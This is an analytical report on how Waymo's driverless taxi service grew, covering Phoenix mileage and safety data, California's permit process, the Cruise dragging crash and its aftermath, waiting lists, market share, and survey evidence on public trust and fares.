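Waymo began giving free rides to invited members of the public in April 2017. In December 2018 it launched a paid service, Waymo One, for hundreds of those early riders. The cars had safety drivers, and Waymo (2018) said it was "proceeding carefully". Fortune (2019) reported that by May 2019 about 1,000 people, all invited, could use the service across roughly 100 square miles of suburbs southeast of Phoenix. That summer Waymo began sending cars without safety drivers to a few hundred early riders, who had signed agreements not to discuss the rides publicly, according to Transport Topics'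 *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. In early 2020 the company was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10%, or between 50 and 200, were driverless.

The pandemic interrupted the service. Waymo (2020) announced its return that October, opening driverless rides first to existing Waymo One customers and then, over several weeks, to anyone with the app. The company initially warned that cars would be scarce. It later added to the announcement that it had worked through the waiting list and that anyone in the area could now get a ride instantly.

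Teoh and colleagues give Waymo's Phoenix mileage for 2020 and 2024. Subtracting other cities' miles from Waymo's totals gives estimates for the years between.

| Year | Driverless miles in Phoenix (millions) | Area open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.074 | about 50 square miles of suburbs, from October |
| 2021 | about 0.3 | the same suburbs |
| 2022 | about 0.45 | downtown and an airport train station added by December |
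| 2023 | about 6.5 | much more of the metropolitan area, from May |
| 2024 | 20.9 | 315 square miles by early 2025 |

The year 2020 is an unusually low starting point because of the pandemic and the October opening, but growth was also slow in 2021 and 2022. Even including San Francisco, Waymo did not reach one million driverless miles until January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. Its Phoenix mileage then rose about fourteenfold in a year.

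In mid-2021, Waymo's Phoenix service was smaller than it had been with safety drivers. Duffy (2021), in *We spent two days riding Waymo's driverless taxis*, reported that it provided hundreds of rides a week, down from 1,000 or more before the pandemic, and covered about half the area open to invited riders in 2019.

### What 6.1 million miles could establish

Arizona did not judge whether the cars were safe enough, so Waymo had to. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how. The company used simulation, closed courses and public roads to test whether the cars avoided crashes, finished trips without a human driver and obeyed traffic rules. It then approved a particular vehicle for a particular operating domain and use. A new suburb or car model therefore needed new internal approval, though the state required none.

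In the same month, Waymo published its crash data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covered 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. To estimate how the automation would have done alone, the researchers simulated each moment when a safety driver had taken over. The simulated car started from the real car's position and speed and used its recorded sensor data. If its path crossed someone else's, a separate model predicted how that person would have braked or swerved.

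More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. In total there were 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Eight were hard enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, three real and five simulated. The researchers expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries, and in nearly all of them another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. The worst was a simulated collision in which a driver turned left across the Waymo's path.

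This was unusually detailed evidence for 2020, but it could not show that the cars were safer than human drivers. The simulated results depended on Waymo's own models, which predicted a single reaction to each situation, although a distracted driver might have reacted later or not at all. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw meaningful conclusions about how often severe crashes happen.

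The 65,000 driverless miles were even weaker evidence. Kusano and colleagues later estimated that human drivers in Phoenix had 1.81 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.12 per 65,000 miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have had an 89% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. To show a significantly lower rate, Waymo would have needed about 1.7 million driverless miles without an injury crash, and it did not drive that many driverless miles in Phoenix until 2023.

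### Weak demand in the suburbs

Waymo chose Phoenix partly because it was neither too easy nor too hard to drive in. Tech Brew (2022) mentions its fast roads, difficult left turns, lack of snow and friendly regulators. But the suburbs where Waymo started were a poor market for taxis. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* argues that this caused much of the delay. Almost every household in those suburbs had a car, and customers lived far apart, so a taxi spent much of its time waiting or driving to its next pickup. The places where people most often want a taxi, such as city centers and airports, were outside the service area and harder to drive in.

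The evidence about customers fits this account. In August 2021, Tech Brew (2021) interviewed about two dozen people in the service area. All of them knew of Waymo, but none had ridden in one, and almost none realized that the driverless service was open to the public. The sample was small and informal, but it suggests weak publicity as well as weak demand. Dave and Jin (2021) of Reuters reported that one regular customer, an engineer named John Mitkowski, paid $8 each way for a three-mile commute but needed other transport to reach the airport, the nearby university and some of his favorite golf courses.

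Long waits, however, suggest that there were too few cars. One customer told Dave and Jin about waiting 30 minutes and turning to Lyft, which cost $4 more at dinnertime but came 26 minutes sooner. Duffy also waited half an hour at 5:30 one afternoon, and found Waymo's fares about 10% higher than Uber's and Lyft's. Waymo said most people who opened the app saw waits of under 10 minutes.

Waymo probably had enough vehicles. Duffy estimated that it had more than 300 minivans in Arizona. If so, the 0.3 million driverless miles of 2021 come to about 1,000 miles per van, which a busy taxi can cover in a week or two. Most of the vans must have been parked or testing with safety drivers. The limit was how many vans Waymo was willing and able to run without a driver.

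### The minivan and its replacement

In 2018 Waymo announced plans to buy a far larger fleet of up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans and 20,000 electric Jaguar I-Pace cars. It had not reached those numbers by the end of 2021, when it said it had introduced hundreds of Jaguars. People familiar with the work told Autoblog (2021) that engineers had to take each vehicle apart and rebuild it by hand, and that one misplaced wire could puzzle them for days. They also said Waymo had cut its orders for minivan parts. Waymo denied that it was short of vehicles, and the low mileage per van supports that denial for Phoenix in 2021. Slow production would have mattered more if Waymo had tried to expand to several cities at once.

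The minivans also carried fourth-generation sensors and computers, while the Jaguars had the fifth generation. Waymo would have had little reason to spend months approving the minivans for new areas when it was about to replace them. This is an inference from the company's approval process, but it fits the timing, since Waymo moved into downtown Phoenix with the Jaguars and retired the minivans in 2023.

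The minivans had trouble with ordinary obstructions. In May 2021 one stopped at a row of traffic cones and blocked a busy road for 14 minutes, then drove away from the technician sent to help it. Its passenger, Joel Johnson, was a student who had documented more than 160 rides. He also noticed that Waymo had removed some of the harder pickup points, which he told Duffy felt "like cheating". Other riders described vans that needed help with freight pallets, a stray stop sign and road-paving equipment.

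Neither bad weather nor the lack of freeway access can have been the main constraint on growth, because driverless mileage rose fourteenfold in 2023 while both limits remained. The minivans did not drive themselves in heavy rain or dust storms, but Phoenix has few such days. When forecasters warned of flash floods in July 2021, Waymo put safety drivers back in the cars and kept offering rides. By 2023 the cars could use roads with speed limits up to 50 mph instead of 45, but riders still could not take freeways, and Kusano and colleagues list heavy rain and blowing sand among the conditions the cars still avoided.

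### Cost and caution

Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Dave and Jin that the cost of staff to monitor the cars and rescue stuck ones could be slowing expansion. Waymo replied that staffing costs did not determine its plans. It published no cost per ride, so outsiders could not check. But Waymo could afford almost any loss on a service this small. At 500 rides a week and $10 a ride, fares would have come to $260,000 a year, while Waymo had raised $5.7 billion since mid-2020. High costs would better explain why Waymo did not launch the service in many more suburbs than why it kept the existing one so small.

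Former employees also blamed caution among senior leaders. In 2017 Waymo had told one new hire that it would be in nine cities within 18 months. Several people told Autoblog that Alphabet became extremely careful after the Uber death in Tempe, and three said Waymo's board had rejected a plan in 2018 to show off the cars in several cities. The directors reportedly feared another Google Glass, the computerized glasses that Google had released too early. Waymo said only that it had gone in a different direction. These accounts are anonymous, and some come from people who left frustrated, but they are consistent with Waymo not expanding even though it had legal permission.

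### Downtown, the airport and the wider city

Waymo started driverless rides in downtown Phoenix in 2022 with employees and selected testers. In December it more than doubled its downtown service area and let the public ride between downtown and a station near the airport, where passengers changed to the airport's train (Waymo (2022)). In May 2023 it expanded to much more of the metropolitan area. By early 2025 the service covered 315 square miles, according to the Arizona Chamber of Commerce.

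The larger area can explain much of the growth, but probably not all of it. Between 2021 and 2024, the area grew to about 6.3 times its size and driverless mileage grew about seventyfold, so the cars drove roughly 11 times as many miles per square mile. The expansion itself would explain part of that increase, because a ride has to begin and end inside the service area, so the number of possible trips rises faster than the area. If people were equally likely to travel between any two points, an area 6.3 times as large would allow about 40 times as many trips (6.3 × 6.3). The actual gain would be smaller because most trips are short, although downtown and the airport draw people from all over the city.

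Waymo was still slow on long trips. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a race between a Waymo and a Tesla soon after the May 2023 expansion. The Tesla took the freeway and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo used ordinary streets and took nearly 55 minutes.

Waymo changed its vehicle, added downtown and the airport station, and widened its territory in just over a year, so Phoenix alone cannot show how much each change contributed. Some of the added mileage may also have come from cars driving without passengers.

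State law is easier to rule out as the cause of the slow years. Waymo could legally have served far more of Phoenix in 2021 than it did, and people inside its small service area could ride without an invitation. The airport needed separate permission, but Waymo had asked about it in 2018 and had not pursued it by late 2021, according to records Reuters obtained. Politics may have slowed growth indirectly. Arizona could suspend a company that broke the rules, and a death in Phoenix might have damaged Waymo's chances in California, so a cautious company had reason to expand slowly.

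The slow years in Phoenix also came before anyone had statistically convincing evidence that the cars were safer, so the public wasn't ignoring good crash data. Mileage there was already rising quickly when Waymo published its first statistically significant injury results in late 2023.

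## San Francisco: the permit fight, the Cruise crash and the opening to all riders

California required Waymo to get permission for nearly every step that Arizona had left to the company. San Francisco was also dense and full of people who already paid for rides, unlike the Phoenix suburbs. If officials held driverless taxis back anywhere in Waymo's early years, the delay should be visible in San Francisco. Yet Waymo got its last major permit for the city in August 2023, took another ten months to open the service to everyone, and grew mostly after that.

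### Two regulators and four permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. A company describes where and in what conditions its cars will drive, and the DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that they can do so safely. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company may carry passengers in those cars and charge fares. Because the DMV judges the driving, the CPUC mostly examines a passenger safety plan, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024). The plan has to explain, for example, how riders will find the right car, how they can reach staff during a trip, and what happens if someone outside threatens them.

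The CPUC began in 2018 with pilot permits, which allowed only free rides. In November 2020 it created "deployment" permits, which let companies charge passengers (CPUC (2020)). Each kind has one version for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without, which makes the four programs listed in CPUC (2022). Most of the dates below come from the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

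| CPUC permit | Safety driver | Fares | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, with safety driver | Yes | No | before 2022 | before 2022 |
| Pilot, driverless | No | No | June 2021 | November 2022 |
| Deployment, with safety driver | Yes | Yes | February 2022 | February 2022 |
| Deployment, driverless | No | Yes | June 2022 (nights, part of the city); August 2023 (whole city) | August 2023 |

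Cruise, which General Motors controlled, took 12 months to go from free driverless rides to paid ones at night, and another 14 to extend paid service to the whole city and to daytime hours. Waymo went from free to paid driverless rides in nine months. California had no permit for charging fares until late 2020, but this delayed Waymo little because it had no driverless miles in San Francisco before 2022.

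### The vote of August 2023

On December 12, 2022, Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco and in part of San Mateo County. The service would run at any hour, in rain and fog, and on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph. Four days later Cruise asked to extend its paid driverless service, then limited to part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., to all of San Francisco at all hours. The CPUC postponed its decision twice and approved both requests on August 10, 2023, by three votes to one.

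The vote changed less than the public argument implied, because both companies could already carry passengers anywhere in the city, at any time and without a safety driver, as long as the rides were free (CPUC (2023)). San Francisco officials still thought fares mattered, because competition for paying customers would give the companies a reason to put many more cars on the street. The city asked the CPUC to suspend its decision soon after the vote, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

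The city's main complaint was about cars that stopped where they shouldn't. Between late May and the end of 2022, people called 911 about 92 unplanned stops, the large majority involving Cruise, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). By June 2023, the city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds in a year. Firefighters had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars that blocked stations, got in the way of fire engines, or drove into emergency scenes and toward hoses, according to *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023).

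Three days before the vote, Waymo told a hearing that its staff took an average of ten minutes to retrieve a stuck car, based on 58 cases. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, testified that a fire can double in size in one minute, and that some cars had been in the way for half an hour while remote staff made suggestions. City officials added that a train stuck behind a car for 15 minutes could disrupt transit schedules for hours.

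The city also lacked data because companies did not have to report stalled cars, so it relied on complaints to count them. Officials acknowledged that most of the incidents they had documented did not involve Waymo, but they couldn't tell whether its cars performed better or drove less. They wanted the CPUC to keep paid driverless service out of downtown and out of rush hour, let fleets grow only in set steps, and publish performance data for 30 days before each expansion.

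The commissioners had little evidence about crashes. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), federal reports through mid-March 2023 showed no injury collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars in California. Cruise had reported five collisions under its night-time permit, none with injuries.

San Francisco submitted its own calculation, in which Waymo's injury rate was higher than the national average for human drivers. The CPUC rejected it, with good reason. The city had used two injury reports from about 1.9 million miles, both involving cars with safety drivers. In one, another driver rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light. In the other, Waymo had no record that any vehicles had touched. The national average was also the wrong comparison for a dense city. At the San Francisco benchmark rate that Kusano and colleagues published four months later, human drivers would have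 had seven or eight police-reported injury crashes over the same distance.

Commissioner John Reynolds voted in favor but said "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. Reynolds had once been a lawyer at Cruise, according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis get the green light on 24/7 service in San Francisco*. By the end of that month the data were nearly good enough. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover count 994,842 driverless Waymo miles in the city and no injury crashes. Human drivers would have had between four and six over that distance, depending on whether one corrects for unreported crashes, and at those rates the chance of having none is 2% or less. But nobody had yet published the benchmark for human drivers. The count also makes Waymo look safer because it ends just before the company's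 first injury crash in the city, which happened by the end of October.

The commissioners who voted yes relied on the rules they had written in 2020, not on a comparison with human drivers. Those rules set no minimum standard for how well a company's cars had to perform, and both companies had met the requirements. Alice Reynolds, the commission's president, and Darcie Houck both gave roughly this reason for voting yes. The CPUC agreed that the stalled cars were hazardous but called the city's reports "anecdotes", too weak a basis for changing its conclusions. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, thought it "short-sighted" to conclude that the companies had good safety records. She wanted an explanation of the incidents first. Houck asked staff to report in three months with options for limiting the number of cars.

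Better crash statistics would probably not have won over the fire department. A car parked across the entrance to a fire station may delay an ambulance without hitting anything, and injury rates don't count such delays. The problem was still there in early 2026, when Waymo's crash record was far stronger. The CPUC was then asking how stalled driverless cars had affected emergency services during power outages in December 2025 (SFMTA (2026)).

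### The Cruise crash and what regulators saw

A week after the vote, a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated. The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service came on October 2. A human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 mph (Smart Cities Dive). Engineers Cruise later hired found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash.

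The next day, Cruise staff met with the DMV and the California Highway Patrol and showed them video from the car. The DMV said the video ended when the car first stopped, according to CalMatters (2023), which obtained the agency's suspension notices. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full recording ten days after the meeting.

Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Nobody from Cruise had told the officials aloud about the dragging. The firm did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Cruise chose and paid the investigators, so their finding about intent deserves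 some caution, although they also criticized the company.

On October 24 the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could still test with safety drivers (Hull and Welch, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, 2023). Two days later the company stopped driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

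Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise since 2016.

Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with safety drivers but never resumed driverless rides. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money the business would need and the growing competition. The crash therefore explains only part of the decision, but Cruise had by then gone 14 months without a driverless service, which must have made further spending harder to justify.

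### Cruise's crash record beside Waymo's

Cruise's cars crashed much more often than Waymo's before October 2023. Chen and Shladover compared the two companies' driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber's human drivers there in 2020.

| Service in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, free driverless rides | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, free driverless rides | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
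| Cruise, paid driverless rides | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |
| Uber, human drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |

Waymo and Cruise faced the same reporting rules, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with Uber. If their crash rates had been equal, Cruise would have had about 24 of the 58 driverless crashes. It had 44, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million times. But Chen and Shladover drew no firm conclusion from so few miles.

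Chen and Shladover's mileage figure for Cruise looks too low. They used state reports, which show only 0.73 million miles through August 2023, but Cruise had announced its first million driverless miles early that year. The state figures may leave out driving that was not part of a passenger service. By Cruise's own comparison, it had 65% fewer collisions over its first million miles than the ride-hailing drivers in the University of Michigan study. That works out to about 23 collisions per million miles for Cruise, which is still 60% above Waymo's rate.

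The insurance institute's study supports the same conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, 32 of them in San Francisco. Waymo had 25 in the city, over a longer period and 16 million miles. The institute had no mileage for Cruise, but Cruise would have needed to drive about 20 million miles in the city to match Waymo's crash rate there, and about 13 million to match the institute's figure for human drivers. Cruise claimed roughly 5 million driverless miles in all cities by the time it stopped, so its crash rate in San Francisco was probably at least four times Waymo's.

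It is less clear whether Cruise was worse than human drivers at avoiding injuries. At least ten of those 41 crashes injured someone, or about two injury crashes per million miles. That is higher than the institute's human benchmark for San Francisco, 1.27, but lower than Kusano and colleagues' figure, 3.98. Waymo's rate is well below both.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) described the safety records of Waymo and Cruise as good, in nearly the same words. It did not compare either company's crashes with its mileage. Without that comparison, a small fleet can look safe because it drives fewer miles and so has fewer collisions.

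### Whether Cruise's collapse slowed Waymo

Cruise's suspension did not stop the California DMV from letting Waymo expand. On January 11, 2024, eleven weeks after the suspension, the DMV approved driverless Waymo service in parts of Los Angeles and more of the peninsula south of San Francisco. Eight days later, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge for rides in those areas.

This application drew five formal protests, including ones from Los Angeles's transportation department and San Mateo County. Waymo's earlier application for San Francisco had drawn one, from the city's agencies. Los Angeles wanted the CPUC to wait for a state bill that would have given cities control over driverless cars. Waymo also had 81 letters of support, up from 38. Its supporters included blind people's organizations, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

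On February 21 the CPUC suspended its review for up to 120 days. California Insider's *Waymo Can Now Expand to Los Angeles and San Francisco Peninsula* reported that staff wanted time to read the responses. Staff approved Waymo's request nine days later, on March 1. The process took 42 days, compared with 241 for Waymo's first application.

Some of that difference was to be expected, because a first application needs a vote by the commissioners. Cruise's request of December 2022 is a better comparison because it was also an expansion that staff could have approved on their own. Staff sent it to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns, and it took 237 days. After the Cruise crash, staff handled the same type of request from Waymo in six weeks and dismissed the protests as attempts to reopen rules the CPUC had already made. The commissioners upheld the staff's decision in June.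 The sponsor of the bill on city control shelved it that year and planned to reintroduce it, according to Government Technology.

Waymo also kept operating throughout San Francisco's legal challenge. After the CPUC refused to reconsider the 2023 permit, the city sued that December and filed a separate case arguing that the state had skipped an environmental review (The Robot Report). In January 2025 an appeals court ruled for the CPUC and criticized the city for extrapolating a crash rate from too little data (Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025)). Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that the judges could overturn the CPUC only if no reasonable person could have reached its conclusions. The ruling is therefore not an independent finding that the cars are safe.

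Cruise's exit also left Waymo as the only company offering driverless rides in San Francisco, and it removed the company behind most of the complaints. In August 2023, Cruise was running 300 cars in the city at night and 100 by day (California Globe). Waymo had about 300 there the following June, according to IoT World Today's *Waymo's Self-Driving Taxis Now Available to All in San Francisco*.

There are some signs that the crash hurt Waymo. The company expanded slowly over the following winter, and in February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set one of its cars on fire. But Waymo has not said that it held back because of Cruise, and a shortage of cars would also have slowed its expansion. The nine-day suspension in February is the only delay in California's permit system that looks like a result of the change in mood after the crash. On balance, Cruise's collapse probably helped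 Waymo, but it set back driverless taxis because San Francisco lost one of its two fleets and needed most of a year to replace the cars.

### The waiting list

Even with permission to charge everyone, Waymo admitted riders from a waiting list, which had more than 100,000 names in August 2023. By the time Waymo dropped the list in late June 2024, nearly 300,000 people had joined it (Waymo (2024)). That total includes visitors and people Waymo had already let in, so fewer were still waiting.

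Waymo has not published a series of weekly ride counts for San Francisco alone, but its driverless mileage there gives a rough idea of the growth. The estimates below are the differences between the totals that Waymo, Kusano and colleagues, and Teoh and colleagues give for different dates.

| Period | Driverless miles in San Francisco (millions) | Average per month (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
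| January to October 2023 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| November and December 2023 | about 0.7 | 0.4 |
| January to March 2024 | about 1.3 | 0.4 |
| April to December 2024 | about 12.2 | 1.4 |

Monthly mileage more than tripled after March 2024. Some of the later miles were outside the city, and some were driven without passengers, so rides may not have risen as much. Waymo opened to all riders in San Francisco midway through the three months in which its weekly rides across all its cities doubled.

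The opening can't have caused this growth by itself, because letting more people request rides from the same number of cars mainly makes waits longer. For mileage to triple, Waymo also had to put more cars on the road or run each one for more hours. Waymo probably used the waitlist to keep the number of customers in line with the number of cars, and dropped it when it could serve more people.

If all 300,000 people on the list had taken one ride a month, they would have taken about 69,000 rides a week, when Waymo was giving a little over 50,000 in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles combined. Los Angeles had a similar list, which grew from about 50,000 names in early 2024 to more than 300,000 before Waymo opened to everyone there that November (Liedtke (2024)). The lists show wide curiosity, but they don't show how many people would keep paying for rides, because signing up was free and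 many may have wanted to try a driverless car only once.

### Waymo's share of the market

Spending data are better evidence that riders came back. YipitData estimates spending on each ride-hailing service from a sample of consumers' purchases. It counts only trips within Waymo's service area, so trips Waymo could not have offered don't lower its share. By its estimate, Waymo's share of spending rose from zero in August 2023 to 22% in November 2024, about the same as Lyft's, and to 27% in April 2025. Waymo probably would not have kept gaining share for ten months after opening to everyone if people had only tried it once for the novelty.

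The estimate's sample may not be typical of riders in San Francisco, where many customers are tourists. Spending also overstates Waymo's share of trips, because its fares were higher than its competitors'. If its average fare was a third higher, for example, 27% of spending would be about 22% of trips. The estimate covers only Waymo's own territory and so excludes trips to the airport, which Waymo could not yet serve. Its share of all ride-hailing in the region was therefore lower. Even so, a fifth of trips within 20 months is a fast change in a market that two companies had shared for a decade.

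### How many months the permits can explain

Waymo waited eight months for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. If a review as quick as the one in early 2024 had been possible, the wait would have been about six and a half months shorter. The delay may have slowed Waymo's growth by less than that, because the company could offer unlimited free driverless rides in the meantime. But it probably discouraged some expansion, since a company has little reason to build a large fleet that can't earn money.

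All eight months came before December 2023, when Waymo published its first significant result on injury crashes, so they aren't part of the 27 months between that result and 500,000 weekly rides. When the study appeared, Waymo already had permission to charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. Permission for Los Angeles and the peninsula came in March 2024, less than three months after the study, and Waymo was already giving free rides in Los Angeles. Freeways and airports required separate approvals, some of which took much longer.

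An earlier vote might still have helped Waymo reach each later milestone some months sooner, but a full eight-month gain is unlikely. Waymo had more than 100,000 people on its waiting list on the day of the vote and took ten months to admit everyone. During that time it had plenty of customers and the law set no cap, so its growth in San Francisco was limited by how many driverless cars it could supply and was willing to run.

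## What people tell pollsters and what riders pay for

While hundreds of thousands of people joined Waymo's waiting lists in San Francisco and Los Angeles, most Americans told pollsters that they did not trust driverless cars. Both could happen because a taxi company can fill its cars with a small share of a city's residents. Distrust can still limit driverless taxis by reducing demand, and distrust among people who will never ride may make politicians less willing to let the cars operate.

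### What the national surveys ask

AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) reports that 13% of drivers surveyed in early 2025 said they would trust a self-driving car. In the same survey, 74% had heard of robotaxis and 53% said they would not choose to ride in one.

Four larger surveys followed in 2026, from the Pew Research Center (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026), the transportation researchers Batur and Pendyala (*America meets the self-driving car*), the market research company JD Power (*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026), and the pollster YouGov (*Driverless Cars*, 2026).

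| Survey | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Favorable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February | 5,119 adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March | 8,567 adults | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% somewhat or very |
| JD Power | April | 2,898 vehicle owners | Comfort riding in one | fewer than 25% |
| YouGov | May | 1,112 adult citizens | Would you want to ride, given the opportunity? | 32% would, 4% already had |

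YouGov's question gets the most positive answers, probably because people can be curious about a ride without expecting to feel comfortable. None of these questions specifies a fare, a wait or the alternatives, so they measure general attitudes, not whether someone would order a particular ride.

Most of these attitudes have not improved as the crash evidence has grown. JD Power's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles, on a 100-point scale, fell five points between 2021 and 2023, to 37 (JD Power, 2023). It was 39 in both 2024 and 2026, although the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%. In Gallup's October 2025 poll, 19% said roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars, down from 28% in 2018 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). AAA's measure of trust fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024 before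 recovering to 13%, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. That recovery is about the smallest change that can be distinguished from chance with a sample of 888 people.

*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, also found that comfort with robotaxis declined significantly over that period. But the foundation asked about cars that can drive themselves anywhere at any time, which no company offers. Someone could sensibly distrust such a car and still ride in a Waymo in Phoenix.

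YouGov's results are more encouraging. In May 2026, 28% of Americans expected driverless cars to improve road safety, up from 19% in an earlier edition of the survey. The share who expected them to worsen it was 32%, down from 39%.

### Who has ridden, and why

Surveys don't reliably identify people who have ridden in a driverless car. The share who say they have is 4% in YouGov's survey, 5% in Pew's, 7% in Batur and Pendyala's and 10% in Gallup's. Gallup's figure would mean about 27 million adults had ridden in one by October 2025, but Waymo had probably given fewer than 20 million paid rides by then, many of them to repeat customers. Some respondents were probably thinking of a Tesla with driver assistance or a car with a safety driver.

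A local survey gives a more believable number. In spring 2026, the University of Southern California asked 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County how they had traveled over the past year, as part of its LABarometer survey. Five percent had used a driverless taxi and 28% had used Uber or Lyft. If 5% is right for a county where Waymo operates, the national figure should be well below that.

Living near the service had not convinced most Angelenos that it was safe. In the survey, 9% rated driverless taxis "safe" or "very safe" from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. Ratings were low across the board, though, with 27% for private cars and 12% for Uber and Lyft. The difference between driverless taxis and Uber and Lyft was not statistically significant.

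Driverless taxis did better on safety from harassment and crime, which 23% rated as good, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Women accounted for nearly all of that difference. Among them, 21% considered driverless taxis safe in this respect, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. YouGov's national survey also suggests that people see advantages unrelated to crashes. Asked how a driverless taxi might be better than one with a driver, 45% chose not having to tip, 34% no social interaction, and 17% fewer accidents. Many customers may be paying for the absence of a driver.

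### Whether riding creates trust

People who have ridden in a driverless car trust the technology much more than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone. In 2024, JD Power found confidence of 76% among riders, 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, and 20% nationally. The samples were 733 people in five cities and 3,000 nationwide, according to Smart Cities Dive.

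These gaps would exist even if riding changed nobody's mind, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to try one. In Pew's data, very comfortable riders make up about 2% of all adults and very comfortable non-riders about 5%. If all 7% had felt that way from the start and two in seven of them had sought out a ride, the gap would still appear. Riders also differ from other people in ways that predict comfort. Batur and Pendyala found that 18% of people with graduate degrees said they had ridden, compared with 3% of those with some college education, and that people with graduate degrees were more comfortable with the cars in general.

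This problem is more obvious in Waymo's *Seeing is believing*, which concluded that people accept self-driving technology more when they know more about it. That conclusion was based on a survey of about 200 Phoenix residents who already described themselves as informed and favorable.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by surveying the same people before and after a ride. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) did this with 31 drivers using an automated car in real traffic for the first time. Their average trust score rose from 4.84 to 6.12, a large change compared with the differences between individuals. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) followed 161 people who took a test ride in an automated shuttle. People with high incomes or long commutes were more doubtful about comfort at first but liked the shuttle more after a good ride, while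 abrupt braking made opinions worse. A good ride therefore probably builds trust. Neither study followed taxi customers, so the size of the effect could differ for them.

Time alone has not had the same effect. The AAA Foundation surveyed 316 drivers twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. In the first survey, 34% said they would be most comfortable owning a car with one of the two highest levels of automation. By the second, that had dropped to about 25%, and the most common preference was driver assistance.

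### Fares and waiting times

Waymo's customers have paid more than Uber's and Lyft's, and usually waited longer. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected quotes in the San Francisco area in April 2025 and again from November 27, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In the second round it simulated 94,348 ride requests, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap*, which also gives the waiting times.

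| Service | Average fare, April 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Average wait, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla, with safety driver | | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

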